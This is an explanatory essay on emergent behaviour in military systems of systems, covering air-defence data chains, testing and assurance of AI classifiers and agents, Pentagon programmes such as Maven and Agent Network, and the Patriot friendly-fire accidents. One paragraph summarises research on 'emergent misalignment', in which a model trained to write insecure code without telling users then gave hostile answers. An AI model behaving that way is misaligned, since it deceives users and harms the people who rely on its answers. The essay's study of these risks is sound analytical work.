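# Emergent Behaviour of AI Models in Military Systems of Systems

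## Military systems of systems and the AI models inside them

Armed forces connect AI models to radars, weapons, databases, crews and other software. A test agency can run a model alone on thousands of recorded cases and find that it meets its requirement. But once engineers connect the model to the equipment that supplies its inputs and acts on its outputs, the whole system may do something that nobody tested. Engineers use the term emergent behaviour for behaviour that comes from interactions among the parts and that tests of the parts alone do not show. Most of the documented accidents involve older automation that follows fixed rules, so applying their lessons to AI models requires a separate argument.

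### Systems of systems

A system of systems is a set of systems that could each work alone, that different organisations run and manage independently, and that someone has connected to do something together. The standard criteria, which the systems engineer Mark Maier set out in 1998, are operational independence, managerial independence, geographic distribution, gradual evolution and emergent behaviour. The first two matter most. Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* explains that operational independence means each member can provide a useful service outside the whole, and managerial independence means separate organisations manage the members by their own policies and rules.

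A tank does not meet these criteria. Its engine and gun are complicated, but neither does anything useful alone, and one programme office controls both. A network of air-defence radars and missile batteries does meet them. A ship's radar serves the ship even when the network is down, and the navy updates the radar's software on its own schedule. An army battery that relies on the radar's reports may learn of an update only afterwards or not at all.

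Maier's scheme had three classes, and the US Defense Department later worked with four. IEEE's reference page *Systems Of Systems* distinguishes the four by their degree of central authority. The military examples below are illustrations, and real forces mix the types.

| Type | Who is in charge | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, though members keep some independence | Future Combat Systems, a US Army plan for one family of networked vehicles, sensors and drones, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009 |
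| Acknowledged | The whole has recognised objectives and a manager with limited authority | US missile defence, in which one agency coordinates Army batteries and Navy ships that their own services run |
| Collaborative | Members coordinate voluntarily | A coalition air operation in which each nation keeps its own equipment and rules of engagement |
| Virtual | Nobody | The Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's former name for its worldwide mass of networks and computers |

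The type matters for testing because it determines who can order a change. The owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to make members change their designs, according to *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, a page in the systems engineering handbook SEBoK. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, the members' owners decide for themselves. A coalition commander can therefore only ask each nation to freeze its software for a joint test.

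### One air-defence engagement

The following engagement is a composite of ordinary air-defence practice, with invented numbers. An unidentified object 80 kilometres from a port is flying low towards it at 250 metres a second, which gives the defenders a little over five minutes. An interface is any point where the output of one part of the system becomes the input of another.

The radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. For each echo it records the range, bearing, height, closing speed and time, all with some error. A bearing error of 0.2 degrees misplaces an object at this distance by about 280 metres. Software at the radar links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity.

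The data link carries the track to other units as a short message in a fixed format. The message holds a track number, position, speed, heading, any identity so far and a coarse rating of the track's quality. It does not hold the raw echoes, so nobody downstream can re-examine them. Delay matters as well. If the message arrives four seconds late and the receiver treats it as fresh, the object is a kilometre from where the receiver places it. Where two services use different formats, a gateway translates between them. Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, describes US work on such gateways and on a data layer that all levels of an Army division share. (His speed figures read as promotion: the time from sensor to weapon falls to milliseconds in one sentence and to seconds in another.)

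Track fusion software receives tracks from several radars, works out which ones refer to the same object, and merges those into one track with a single estimate of position and speed. If two radars disagree about an aircraft by more than the software's tolerance, the software records it as two tracks. The software also attaches the result of identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which aircraft show that they are friendly. Here the object has not replied, which is consistent with both an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

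The AI classifier takes in the fused track's speed, height and manoeuvres, along with the radar signature and the IFF result. It outputs a label and a score, such as "cruise missile, 0.91". It gets no information about disagreement between the radars unless the fusion software passes it on.

The decision aid, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who decides, takes the label, the track and the state of the available weapons. It ranks the threats and pairs each with an interceptor. The American services call this pairing "match effectors", and the U.S. Air Force's *DAF battle network as lethal as ever says C3BM leader* describes a 2025 event in Las Vegas that aimed to design AI services to help operators with it. The operator sees a symbol on a screen, a recommended weapon and the time left to fire, and the symbol may be a red marker that replaces the 0.91.

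The operator answers yes or no. What the operator knows from other sources, such as a phone call about a late airliner, can affect the machinery only through that answer.

The interceptor receives a launch order and a predicted meeting point, then in-flight corrections from the same fused track. In the last seconds, its own seeker guides it. The radar then observes either debris or a surviving object, and this observation becomes a new input at the start of the chain.

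All of these parts, connected and in use with their crews, make up the assembly. Its configuration is the exact versions, settings and connections at a given moment. Adjusting a tolerance in the fusion software changes the configuration and can alter what the classifier receives, even though the classifier itself is unchanged.

### What a test can take as its object

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three nested levels at which testers can examine an AI product. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. The paper concerns AI that pursues a goal in that setting without step-by-step instructions.

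The innermost level is the model, a trained network. Developers cannot read its workings, so testers observe how it responds to selected inputs. Even at this level, good results on some tasks are a poor guide to results on others. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a War on the Rocks commentary in favour of military agents, cites raw results from the evaluation group METR in which one frontier model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task.

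An agent is a model combined with memory, tools it can call, and a control loop that feeds each result into the next step. An agent in the engagement above might choose which radars to query before it labels the object. Its inputs then depend partly on its own earlier outputs, so a tester cannot list them all beforehand. An agent that keeps a memory also changes from week to week, even if its software stays the same.

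The deployed system consists of agents, operators and the organisation around them. Installing an agent changes who decides what, who shares information with whom and who knows what. These changes alone can affect crew performance, and a laboratory test of the agent will not show the effect.

Testing also proceeds in stages. A component test examines one part alone, as when a laboratory runs the classifier on recorded tracks. An integration test connects parts and checks the interfaces, for example whether the score arrives in the right field, in the right range and on time. An assembly test runs everything together with crews, in an exercise or a live firing. Richard and colleagues sorted 240 practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents. Their stages are component testing, integration testing and monitoring after deployment, since some evidence about an assembly only appears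 in service.

The level tested and the stage of testing are separate, and a bare statement that a product "passed testing" specifies neither. For example, a contractor can run a component test on a model or on a whole agent. Integration tests can also pass when two components use the same data differently. Suppose a classifier's designers meant 0.91 as a ranking score, but the decision aid's designers read it as a 91 per cent probability. A test that checks only whether the number arrives on time and in the right field would still pass.

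Staged testing saves work because testers rely on the results of the previous stage and examine only what the new connections add. They do not, for example, repeat ten thousand classifier trials with a live missile battery attached. This is reasonable as long as the classifier behaves in the battery as it did in the laboratory.

### The assurance case

Engineers justify trust in a system with an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claims. Suppose the claim is that the classifier, once installed at the port, will label fewer than one airliner in 10,000 as hostile. The evidence is a component test on 50,000 recorded airliner tracks, in which the classifier mislabelled two, or one in 25,000, well within the limit.

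The argument is that the recorded tracks resemble the tracks the port's fusion software will deliver, and it is the part most likely to be left unstated. If that software sometimes splits one airliner into two tracks with jumping speeds, and the recordings contain no such tracks, the claim may be false even though the test result is accurate. More trials on the same recordings would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the error rate on the wrong population of tracks.

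Richard and colleagues identify the same weakness. Testers collect evidence from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. The evidence supports a claim about the system in the field only if all four match that system. Without a sound argument that they do, a programme can have clear claims and plenty of data but only the appearance of assurance.

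A hypothetical agent that maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group illustrates why such systems are hard to test. The agent chooses which sensors to query according to its own estimate of where the picture has gaps, so the completeness of the picture depends partly on the system under test. When the watch changes, it gives the new officer a mix of past inferences and observations, which the officer cannot tell apart. The agent's behaviour has changed because of memory it accumulated after testing, but its version number is the same, so the configuration record shows no change and nothing in current practice prompts a new test.

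They conclude more broadly that AI agents weaken eight assumptions on which established test methods rest. They worked from public documents and a dozen interviews, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. They mostly inferred the weakening from the properties of agents, without experiments. Their paper also leaves out narrow classifiers like the one in the port example, where the argument can fail simply because the inputs changed. On their account, it may still be possible to assure a narrow claim, such as trust in one agent for one advisory role under stated conditions, even when a broad claim about the whole system cannot be assured.

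### How far integration has gone by late 2026

The US military already runs much of its data through one AI-enabled platform, Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, begun by the Pentagon in 2017. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a trade-press account of remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief, the software company Palantir combines sensor and intelligence feeds in Maven so that users can identify targets, weigh responses and follow the outcome on one interface. One product thus covers the fusion, classification and decision aid in the engagement described above. Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report from March, describes a deputy secretary's letter that called Maven's integration essential and gave September as the time frame. The report also says American forces had used the system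 in strikes on Iran.

Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the same figure. This consolidation removes interfaces, which leaves fewer chances for mistranslation, but it also allows one fusion error to reach every user who once had a separate system to compare against.

Palantir, a supplier, maintains that people designate and approve every target, but that does not establish how much their approval achieves. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

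Agent Network moves from one platform to many cooperating agents. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The network builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from a smaller firm, Lumbra. Officials say it does not select or strike targets by itself. They also promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but do not specify whether the tests will cover the models, the agents or the network with its users. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target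 options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concern about how the military will govern such agents.

Meanwhile, more people are adding parts to these systems. Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 agents with simple tools, according to Williams's *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, though these do routine work on unclassified networks. Closer to operations, a Pentagon task force embeds with units and builds agents there on platforms that include Maven. One agent, built in a tent at Fort Campbell, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 by the task force's own figures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Army Cyber Command is assembling a team of agents for network defence and attack. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human still checks all of their work,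 and that his staff decide "daily and weekly" what to let the agents do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). At that pace, a test report could describe a division of work between staff and agents that has already changed.

The clearest public case of models directing other models in an armed system comes from the start-up Scout AI (2026), which publicised a demonstration in central California in February. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) recounts the sequence as reported by the company and the magazine *Wired*. A person typed a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) planned the mission and delegated tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. Those models issued commands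 to the driving and flight-control software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

The interfaces in this arrangement differ from the fixed message formats of a data link. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, the supplier's account, explains that the large model reads each vehicle's documentation and generates instructions in the format the vehicle accepts, but assigns tasks in ordinary language. A tester can check that an instruction is well formed, but has no list of permitted messages for checking a task assigned in ordinary language.

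The accounts also leave some doubt about the human role. In the supplier's version, the system submits its plan for approval before it acts, but Jacobs writes that the strike sequence ran without real-time human intervention. Both can be true if a person approved the plan and nobody intervened afterwards. One filmed success against a stationary or near-stationary test target is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the company expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

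## What counts as emergent behaviour

Engineers and philosophers apply the word "emergent" to different things. Definitions range from ones so broad that almost everything a working air-defence network does is emergent to ones so narrow that no radar, computer or weapon has ever shown emergent behaviour. A tester has to choose a definition, because it determines what to look for and where.

### Definitions in use

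Systems engineers often start from the work of the British systems theorist Peter Checkland. *Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, quotes his principle that some properties are "meaningful only when attributed to the whole, not to its parts". For instance, ammonia has a pungent smell, although it forms from two odourless gases.

This definition is too broad for testing because it covers ordinary design successes such as controlled flight, which aircraft engineers routinely predict. It also leaves out some accidents. If a missile battery fires on a friendly aircraft because two radars disagreed about the aircraft's position, the cause lies in the connections between the systems, but the definition excludes the accident because firing on a friendly aircraft is also something a single battery can do.

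The philosopher Mark Bedau called a state P of a whole system S weakly emergent if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation", where D is the set of rules by which the system's parts change (quoted in Baker, *Emergence and Simulation*). The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Some starting patterns crawl diagonally across the grid, and in general nobody can tell what a pattern will do without running the rule step by step. In air defence, a formula gives an interceptor's flight time, but it may take a simulation to find out whether four batteries, each with its own reloading time and rule for choosing targets, will leave a gap nine minutes into a raid.

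The philosopher David Chalmers calls behaviour strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from full knowledge of the parts. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Military networks do not qualify, since an engineer with all the code, all the message logs and unlimited time could trace what happened. Investigators rarely have any of these, but that practical limit does not make the behaviour strongly emergent.

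Mark Maier, the systems engineer who proposed the criteria for systems of systems, graded emergence by whether a simulation can reproduce it. *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, by Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, uses a similar scale to test a simulated rescue vessel. Behaviour is weakly emergent if simulation reproduces it consistently. It is strongly emergent if it fits the known properties of the parts but simulation reproduces it only occasionally, and nobody can explain why.

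This scale is practical, but a behaviour's rating depends on the simulator as well as the system. If a simulator leaves out message delays, behaviour that depends on delays will look strongly emergent until a programmer adds them. Haugen and colleagues allow for this by including "falsely perceived strong emergence" in what they search for. A simulation can also produce behaviour that the real system lacks. *An exploration-based taxonomy for emergent behavior analysis in simulations* (2007) argues that users must explain a strange result before they can tell a valid behaviour from a coding error.

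The social scientist Scott Page, whose scheme Adcock and colleagues also describe, defines weak and strong emergence differently again. For him, weak emergence is expected and wanted, though nobody can predict its exact degree from the parts, while strong emergence is whatever surprises the developers in simulation, testing or service. An engineer who reports "strong emergence" may therefore mean that the behaviour cannot be deduced, that the simulator cannot reproduce it, or only that the team did not expect it.

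### The definition a tester needs

For testing, the most useful definition is the engineers' working one, which counts behaviour as emergent if it comes from interactions between components and component tests do not show it. The first condition concerns the system itself. Engineers can often check it by disconnecting an interface, or by feeding a component recorded inputs in place of live ones, and seeing whether the behaviour stops. The second condition depends on which component tests someone ran, so it reflects the limits of the testers' knowledge. A good report states the findings on each condition separately.

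Surprise is a poor criterion for emergence, because a programme could remove the surprise by circulating a warning without changing the behaviour.

Rushby (2013), a computer scientist who works on software verification, suspects in *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help* that the concept of emergence is "more glitter than substance". He attributes all emergent misbehaviour to ignorance. Engineers may not know every requirement that will matter once the parts are together, everything each part can do, or every way the parts can interact. His example is the traffic jam, which looks mysterious until a modeller adds the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake, after which the jam follows from the rules.

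He is probably right about why people are surprised. But a tester needs to see the traffic jam, and explaining it does not make it visible in a test of one car. Philosophers have had a similar argument over Bedau's definition. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Bedau meant it to describe a feature of the world, while critics such as Jessica Wilson replied that the phrase "only by simulation" can describe only the state of our knowledge. A tester does not have to settle this, because both readings require running the whole system.

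Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argues that emergence depends on the scope of a description, roughly how much of the system it covers, and that talk of higher and lower "levels" has caused confusion. In testing, this means that ten thousand more trials of a classifier would measure the classifier more precisely but still leave out the data link.

Testing components in pairs widens the scope but may still miss some emergent behaviour. Bar-Yam (2004) uses the example of a string of bits that must always contain an odd number of ones. With three bits, the permitted strings are 100, 010, 001 and 111. If all four are equally common, any two of the bits show 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so watching only two reveals no rule. Finding the rule requires watching all three bits over many strings, since a single string cannot reveal a constraint. Bar-Yam calls such a property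 strongly emergent, which adds another meaning to the phrase.

Rushby describes the engineering counterpart. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. They then connect all three, and P fails:

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

Suppose track fusion software sends tracks to a classifier, which must receive each one within a second, while a recorder saves every track. The recorder shares a processor with the fusion software and slows it down when the recorder's disk is nearly full. The tracks then reach the classifier late, even though each pair of components passed its test. Rushby says the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines because of this kind of overlooked interaction. A system can also fail because nobody wrote the requirement down. Two batteries may meet every specification and still fire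 their last missiles at the same decoy, because no requirement forbids it.

### Other causes of the same failure

Suppose a port's air-defence network labels an airliner hostile. Investigators should rule out several ordinary explanations before they call the behaviour emergent.

A bench test would show that a radar is broken. Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, in *Concept-of-Operations for Testing AI Systems*, separate accidents that begin with a component failure from accidents in which nothing failed. Their main example of the second kind is a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 that left the runway at Munich. The airport had moved the antenna of its localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centre line, to make room for larger aircraft. On a day of long departure queues, a controller cleared a small jet to take off from partway down the runway while the 777 approached. The 777's crew had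 decided to practise an automatic landing, and no procedure required them to coordinate this with the controller. The departing jet bent the radio beam, and the 777's landing system followed the beam. Once the wheels touched the ground, the aircraft's logic disabled the button that would have let the crew abort. Sherry and colleagues hypothesise that accidents of this type are now dominant.

The two types can also occur together. Adcock and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada as emergence without any equipment failure, but the official investigation found that alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working and that power lines had sagged into overgrown trees. These faults started the blackout, which then spread through interactions as relays, mostly working as designed, disconnected line after line.

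Settings can also cause failures. If an operator enters the wrong code, checking it against the manual will reveal the mistake. But a combination of settings can fail even when each one is within its permitted range. For example, one radar might round positions to the nearest kilometre while the fusion software merges two reports only if they are within 500 metres of each other. The system would then sometimes show one aircraft as two.

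A classifier may misidentify an airliner that is unlike anything in the test data, perhaps because the airliner is making an emergency descent. The classifier would make the same mistake in a laboratory if someone played it a recording, so the weakness belongs to the classifier. But sometimes another component creates the unusual input, as when fusion software reports one aircraft as two. Only the assembled system produces such inputs, so the resulting error is emergent.

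Finally, an enemy may have caused the confusion, for example by flying a drone behind the airliner and copying its transponder code. Every component may then work as designed, but with false information. Error rates from earlier tests are little help, because the enemy looks for cases where the system fails. Deception and emergence can still overlap, because an enemy who discovers that two batteries disrupt each other under certain conditions can create those conditions on purpose.

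AI researchers use "emergent" in two further senses, both about a single model. The first is the hypothesis, described in LessWrong's *Emergent Behavior (Emergence)*, that an AI system might show new properties simply because it is larger. Researchers have reported abilities, such as multi-step arithmetic, that small language models lacked and larger ones had. Others reply that some of these jumps come from the scoring, since steady improvement looks sudden when nearly correct answers get no credit. The second sense is "emergent misalignment", a term from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a language model on a narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user, and it then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A laboratory can find either effect by testing the model alone, if it asks the right questions, so neither is emergent in the tester's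 sense.

### Mogul's catalogue of harmful emergence

In the 2006 conference paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul proposed that computer scientists sort harmful emergence by type and by cause. The paper offers examples and a research agenda but no experiments, as Gomez (2009) pointed out in *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of student reviews. The types are still useful because each gives a tester something specific to look for. The military cases below are invented.

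Thrashing occurs when a system spends most of its effort switching between jobs. For example, four brigades might share a surveillance drone that takes ten minutes to fly between their areas, with software sending it to the most urgent request. On a quiet day, when priorities change once an hour, the drone watches the ground for 50 of every 60 minutes. When fighting spreads and they change every 12 minutes, it watches for two of every 12.

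Unwanted synchronisation occurs when parts that should act at different times start acting at the same time, as network routers have done. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Floyd and Jacobson in which routers synchronise by exchanging messages and overload the network. In a military version, 12 coastal radars might each go silent for 20 seconds every ten minutes to recalibrate, and restart their ten-minute timers whenever they receive a network-wide update. After one such update, all 12 timers match, and ten minutes later the whole coast loses radar coverage for 20 seconds.

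Oscillation is a repeating swing between states. For example, two batteries might share two radio channels, with each battery's software switching to the emptier channel every five seconds. If both start on channel A, both switch to B because it is empty, and five seconds later both switch back. They interfere with each other constantly, although a free channel is always available.

Deadlock is a standstill in which each part waits for another. For example, a battery will not switch on its precise tracking radar until the command post confirms that the target is hostile, and the command post will not confirm this until it has a precise track. Each rule is sensible by itself, since the first hides the battery from the enemy and the second protects airliners.

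In a livelock, the parts of a system keep running but make no progress. For example, a planning program takes three seconds to match weapons to targets and starts again whenever a new track arrives. It worked in tests with a new track every ten seconds, but in a raid that brings one every two seconds, it never finishes a plan. A display of processor activity would still show the program as busy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) treats oscillations that block progress as one form of livelock, but notes that some livelocks never repeat a pattern. A monitor that looks only for repetition would miss the stalled planner.

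Tests of single components miss deadlocks and livelocks because, as *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) explains, these are properties of a program's execution as a whole. Checking every combination of component states is also rarely possible, since ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

Some of these conditions also persist after their trigger has ended. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* describes overloads sustained by feedback among components that each work correctly. Suppose units resend every unacknowledged message, and a brief burst of traffic delays the acknowledgements. The resent messages cause more delay, which causes more resending, and the network may stay overloaded after the burst ends. Whether it does depends partly on loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows on each trip round the loop. According to the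 paper, systems that each recover reliably on their own can produce such failures when combined.

Mogul's list of causes includes massive scale and decentralised control. Another student in Gomez's thread objected that people design for both on purpose. The objection is fair if the list is meant as a list of errors, but it also explains why armed forces cannot simply remove the causes. For example, a network needs decentralised control to survive the loss of its headquarters.

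### Three hard cases

In this example, a radar and a gun's software both work correctly on their own. The radar reports a drone's height above sea level, but the software is designed for height above the ground. Both suppliers tested on the coast, where the two heights are nearly the same, and the joint test there also passed. The army then moves the gun to a plateau 900 metres above sea level. When a drone flies 300 metres above the plateau, the radar reports its height as 1,200 metres. This is over the software's 1,000-metre limit, so the gun does not engage the drone.

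Suppose a transport aircraft's transponder is stuck on the code of another aircraft 60 kilometres away. The network's fusion software gives codes more weight than positions, so it merges the two aircraft into one track. Their reports arrive alternately, ten seconds apart, so the track appears to move at six kilometres a second. The classifier labels it a ballistic missile, which would be correct for an object moving at that speed.

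The last case is a swarm of 30 drones searching a valley. Each drone keeps about 200 metres from its neighbours and moves towards ground that none of them has covered recently. No drone stores a plan for the whole search. Together they sweep the valley, as their designers intended.

| Definition | Gun ignores the drone | False missile from a faulty transponder | Swarm sweeps the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
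| Property of the whole (Checkland) | Not emergent, since a single gun can ignore a drone | Emergent, if the property is the false picture that the network shares | Emergent |
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau) | Not emergent | Not emergent | Probably emergent |
| Not deducible even in principle (Chalmers) | Not emergent | Not emergent | Not emergent |
| Graded by simulation (Maier) | Weak at most | Weak at most, once someone simulates the fault | Weak |
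| Graded by expectation (Page) | Strong | Strong, if nobody foresaw it | Weak |
| Interactions that component tests do not show | Emergent | The fault is not emergent, but the false missile is | Emergent |

The height mismatch shows why Bedau's definition does not suit a tester. The mismatch is not weakly emergent, because anyone who compares the two manuals can find it by subtraction, yet no test of the radar or the gun alone would reveal it. The word "strong" also conveys little, since Page's scheme puts this simple arithmetical error in its most alarming class.

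Engineers would disagree about how to classify the transponder case. Sherry and colleagues reserve the term "interaction accident" for cases in which nothing failed, so they would call this one a component failure. Rushby explicitly includes cases in which one component's failure upsets the interaction between two others. His approach is safer for testing. Repairing the transponder removes this false missile, but the next stuck code will produce another, because the fusion software still gives codes priority over positions. A tester who files the incident under "broken transponder" will probably not examine the fusion software.

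Emergent behaviour can be useful and expected, as it is in the swarm. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* puts intentional, predictable emergence in machines at the simple end of its classification. Even planned behaviour has to be tested with the drones flying together, because a drone flying alone has no neighbours to respond to. The same rules can also produce unwanted behaviour. If a ridge blocks the radio and the swarm splits, each half may search ground that the other has already covered, even though every drone is obeying its rules.

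Methods exist for finding emergent behaviour automatically. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, tested theirs on a well-known simulation of flocking birds and judged it feasible, though in need of improvement. Emergent behaviour is much easier to find in a simulated flock than in a swarm under fire. Adcock and colleagues report the observation that engineers who exploit emergence successfully have good mathematical models and tightly control variation among the parts. Jamming and losses would remove much of that control.

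### Does the word excuse bad engineering?

Gomez objected that software architects, unlike ants and drivers, usually see the whole system, so an architect who fails to predict what a system will do has just built a buggy one. His classmate James Tavares thought that many of Mogul's examples were bad designs that someone should fix, and he expected the category to shrink as programmers learned from old mistakes. Nygard (2002) noted in *Designing for Emergent Behavior* that traditional system designers treat "unpredictable" as another word for "sloppy".

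The objectors are right about much of this. Computer scientists had a full explanation of deadlock by the early 1970s, and students now learn how to avoid it. A programme that fields a network which deadlocks cannot avoid blame by calling the behaviour emergent. Rushby also gives the objectors some support by noting that the amount of safety-critical software in aircraft and spacecraft doubles about every two years, while the accident rate does not. Careful engineering can evidently keep harmful interactions under control.

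But Gomez's argument assumes an architect with a global view, and a system of systems often has none. In the height example, the radar's supplier and the gun's supplier each delivered a correct product. Fixing the fault requires someone with authority over the connection between them. Calling the failure emergent should direct the blame towards whoever connected the two products and moved them to the plateau without checking. Aviation addresses this problem by making one manufacturer responsible for the complete aircraft and requiring the regulator's approval for design changes. A coalition's air-defence network usually has no equivalent of either.

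## Friendly-fire accidents in automated air defence

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was escorting. The published investigations show which parts failed, which worked as designed, and what the crews knew when they fired. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and contained no AI model, and the published findings on the Gettysburg give no sign of one either.

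### The Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of error because they expected to use it only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

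In Iraq the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no mission against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before midnight on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) uses the British investigation to reconstruct what happened next. The aircraft's flight profile matched the criteria that a Patriot battery's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were broad because they had to cover such missiles anywhere in the world. The battery also sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The battery's crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile coming towards them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

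Coalition forces used two IFF modes, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The RAF board of inquiry deduced that the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely through a loss of power. The equipment had passed a ground check, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. At the battery, the Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought the missing codes made a mistake more likely, but loading them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

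The battery also had no data link to battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could not receive tracks or identifications from other radars and relied on voice messages relayed through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy judges that this relay was too slow to establish the Tornado's identity in the time available.

The Tornado had several protections, but some of them could fail from the same cause. A missing IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile, so a dead transponder both removed the aircraft's proof of identity and made the software more likely to label it a missile. The missing data link cut the Patriot crew off from the wider air picture and also made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. Multiplying the failure rates of these protections as if they were independent would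 have badly underestimated the risk.

The published accounts disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about a minute and thought the software might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events, such as the first appearance of the track and the final prompt to fire.

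### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries leave the software in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby. The software could then select a target but not fire at it.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. Since there was no missile, the seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

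In his earlier report, Hawley instead wrote that the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In that case, a better classifier or a working IFF reply might have saved the aircraft. Neither would have helped much if the track did not correspond to a real object, because nobody was aiming at the F/A-18 until the interceptor's seeker found it. The later version is more detailed and explains how the launch happened, which is a reason to prefer it, but it is a personal recollection written 14 years after the accident.

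In that version of events, the interference was a fault, but everything else worked as designed. The software selected a target, the launcher fired once it was ready, and the seeker homed in on the object in front of it. The standby rule, a safety measure, turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Testing the radar, the launcher or the interceptor alone would not have revealed this, but anyone who compared the new rule with the manual for automatic mode could have worked it out.

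An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since both crews had done what their instructors had taught them.

### Rare errors and many aircraft

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. The task force then examined the friendly-fire incidents, which included a third case, in which a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy one. It identified three shortfalls:

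- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the task force could not understand why nobody had fixed it.
- The air-defence systems shared too little information. Planners tended to assume that Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships exchanged data routinely and agreed on which track was which. The links and the means of matching tracks did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone".
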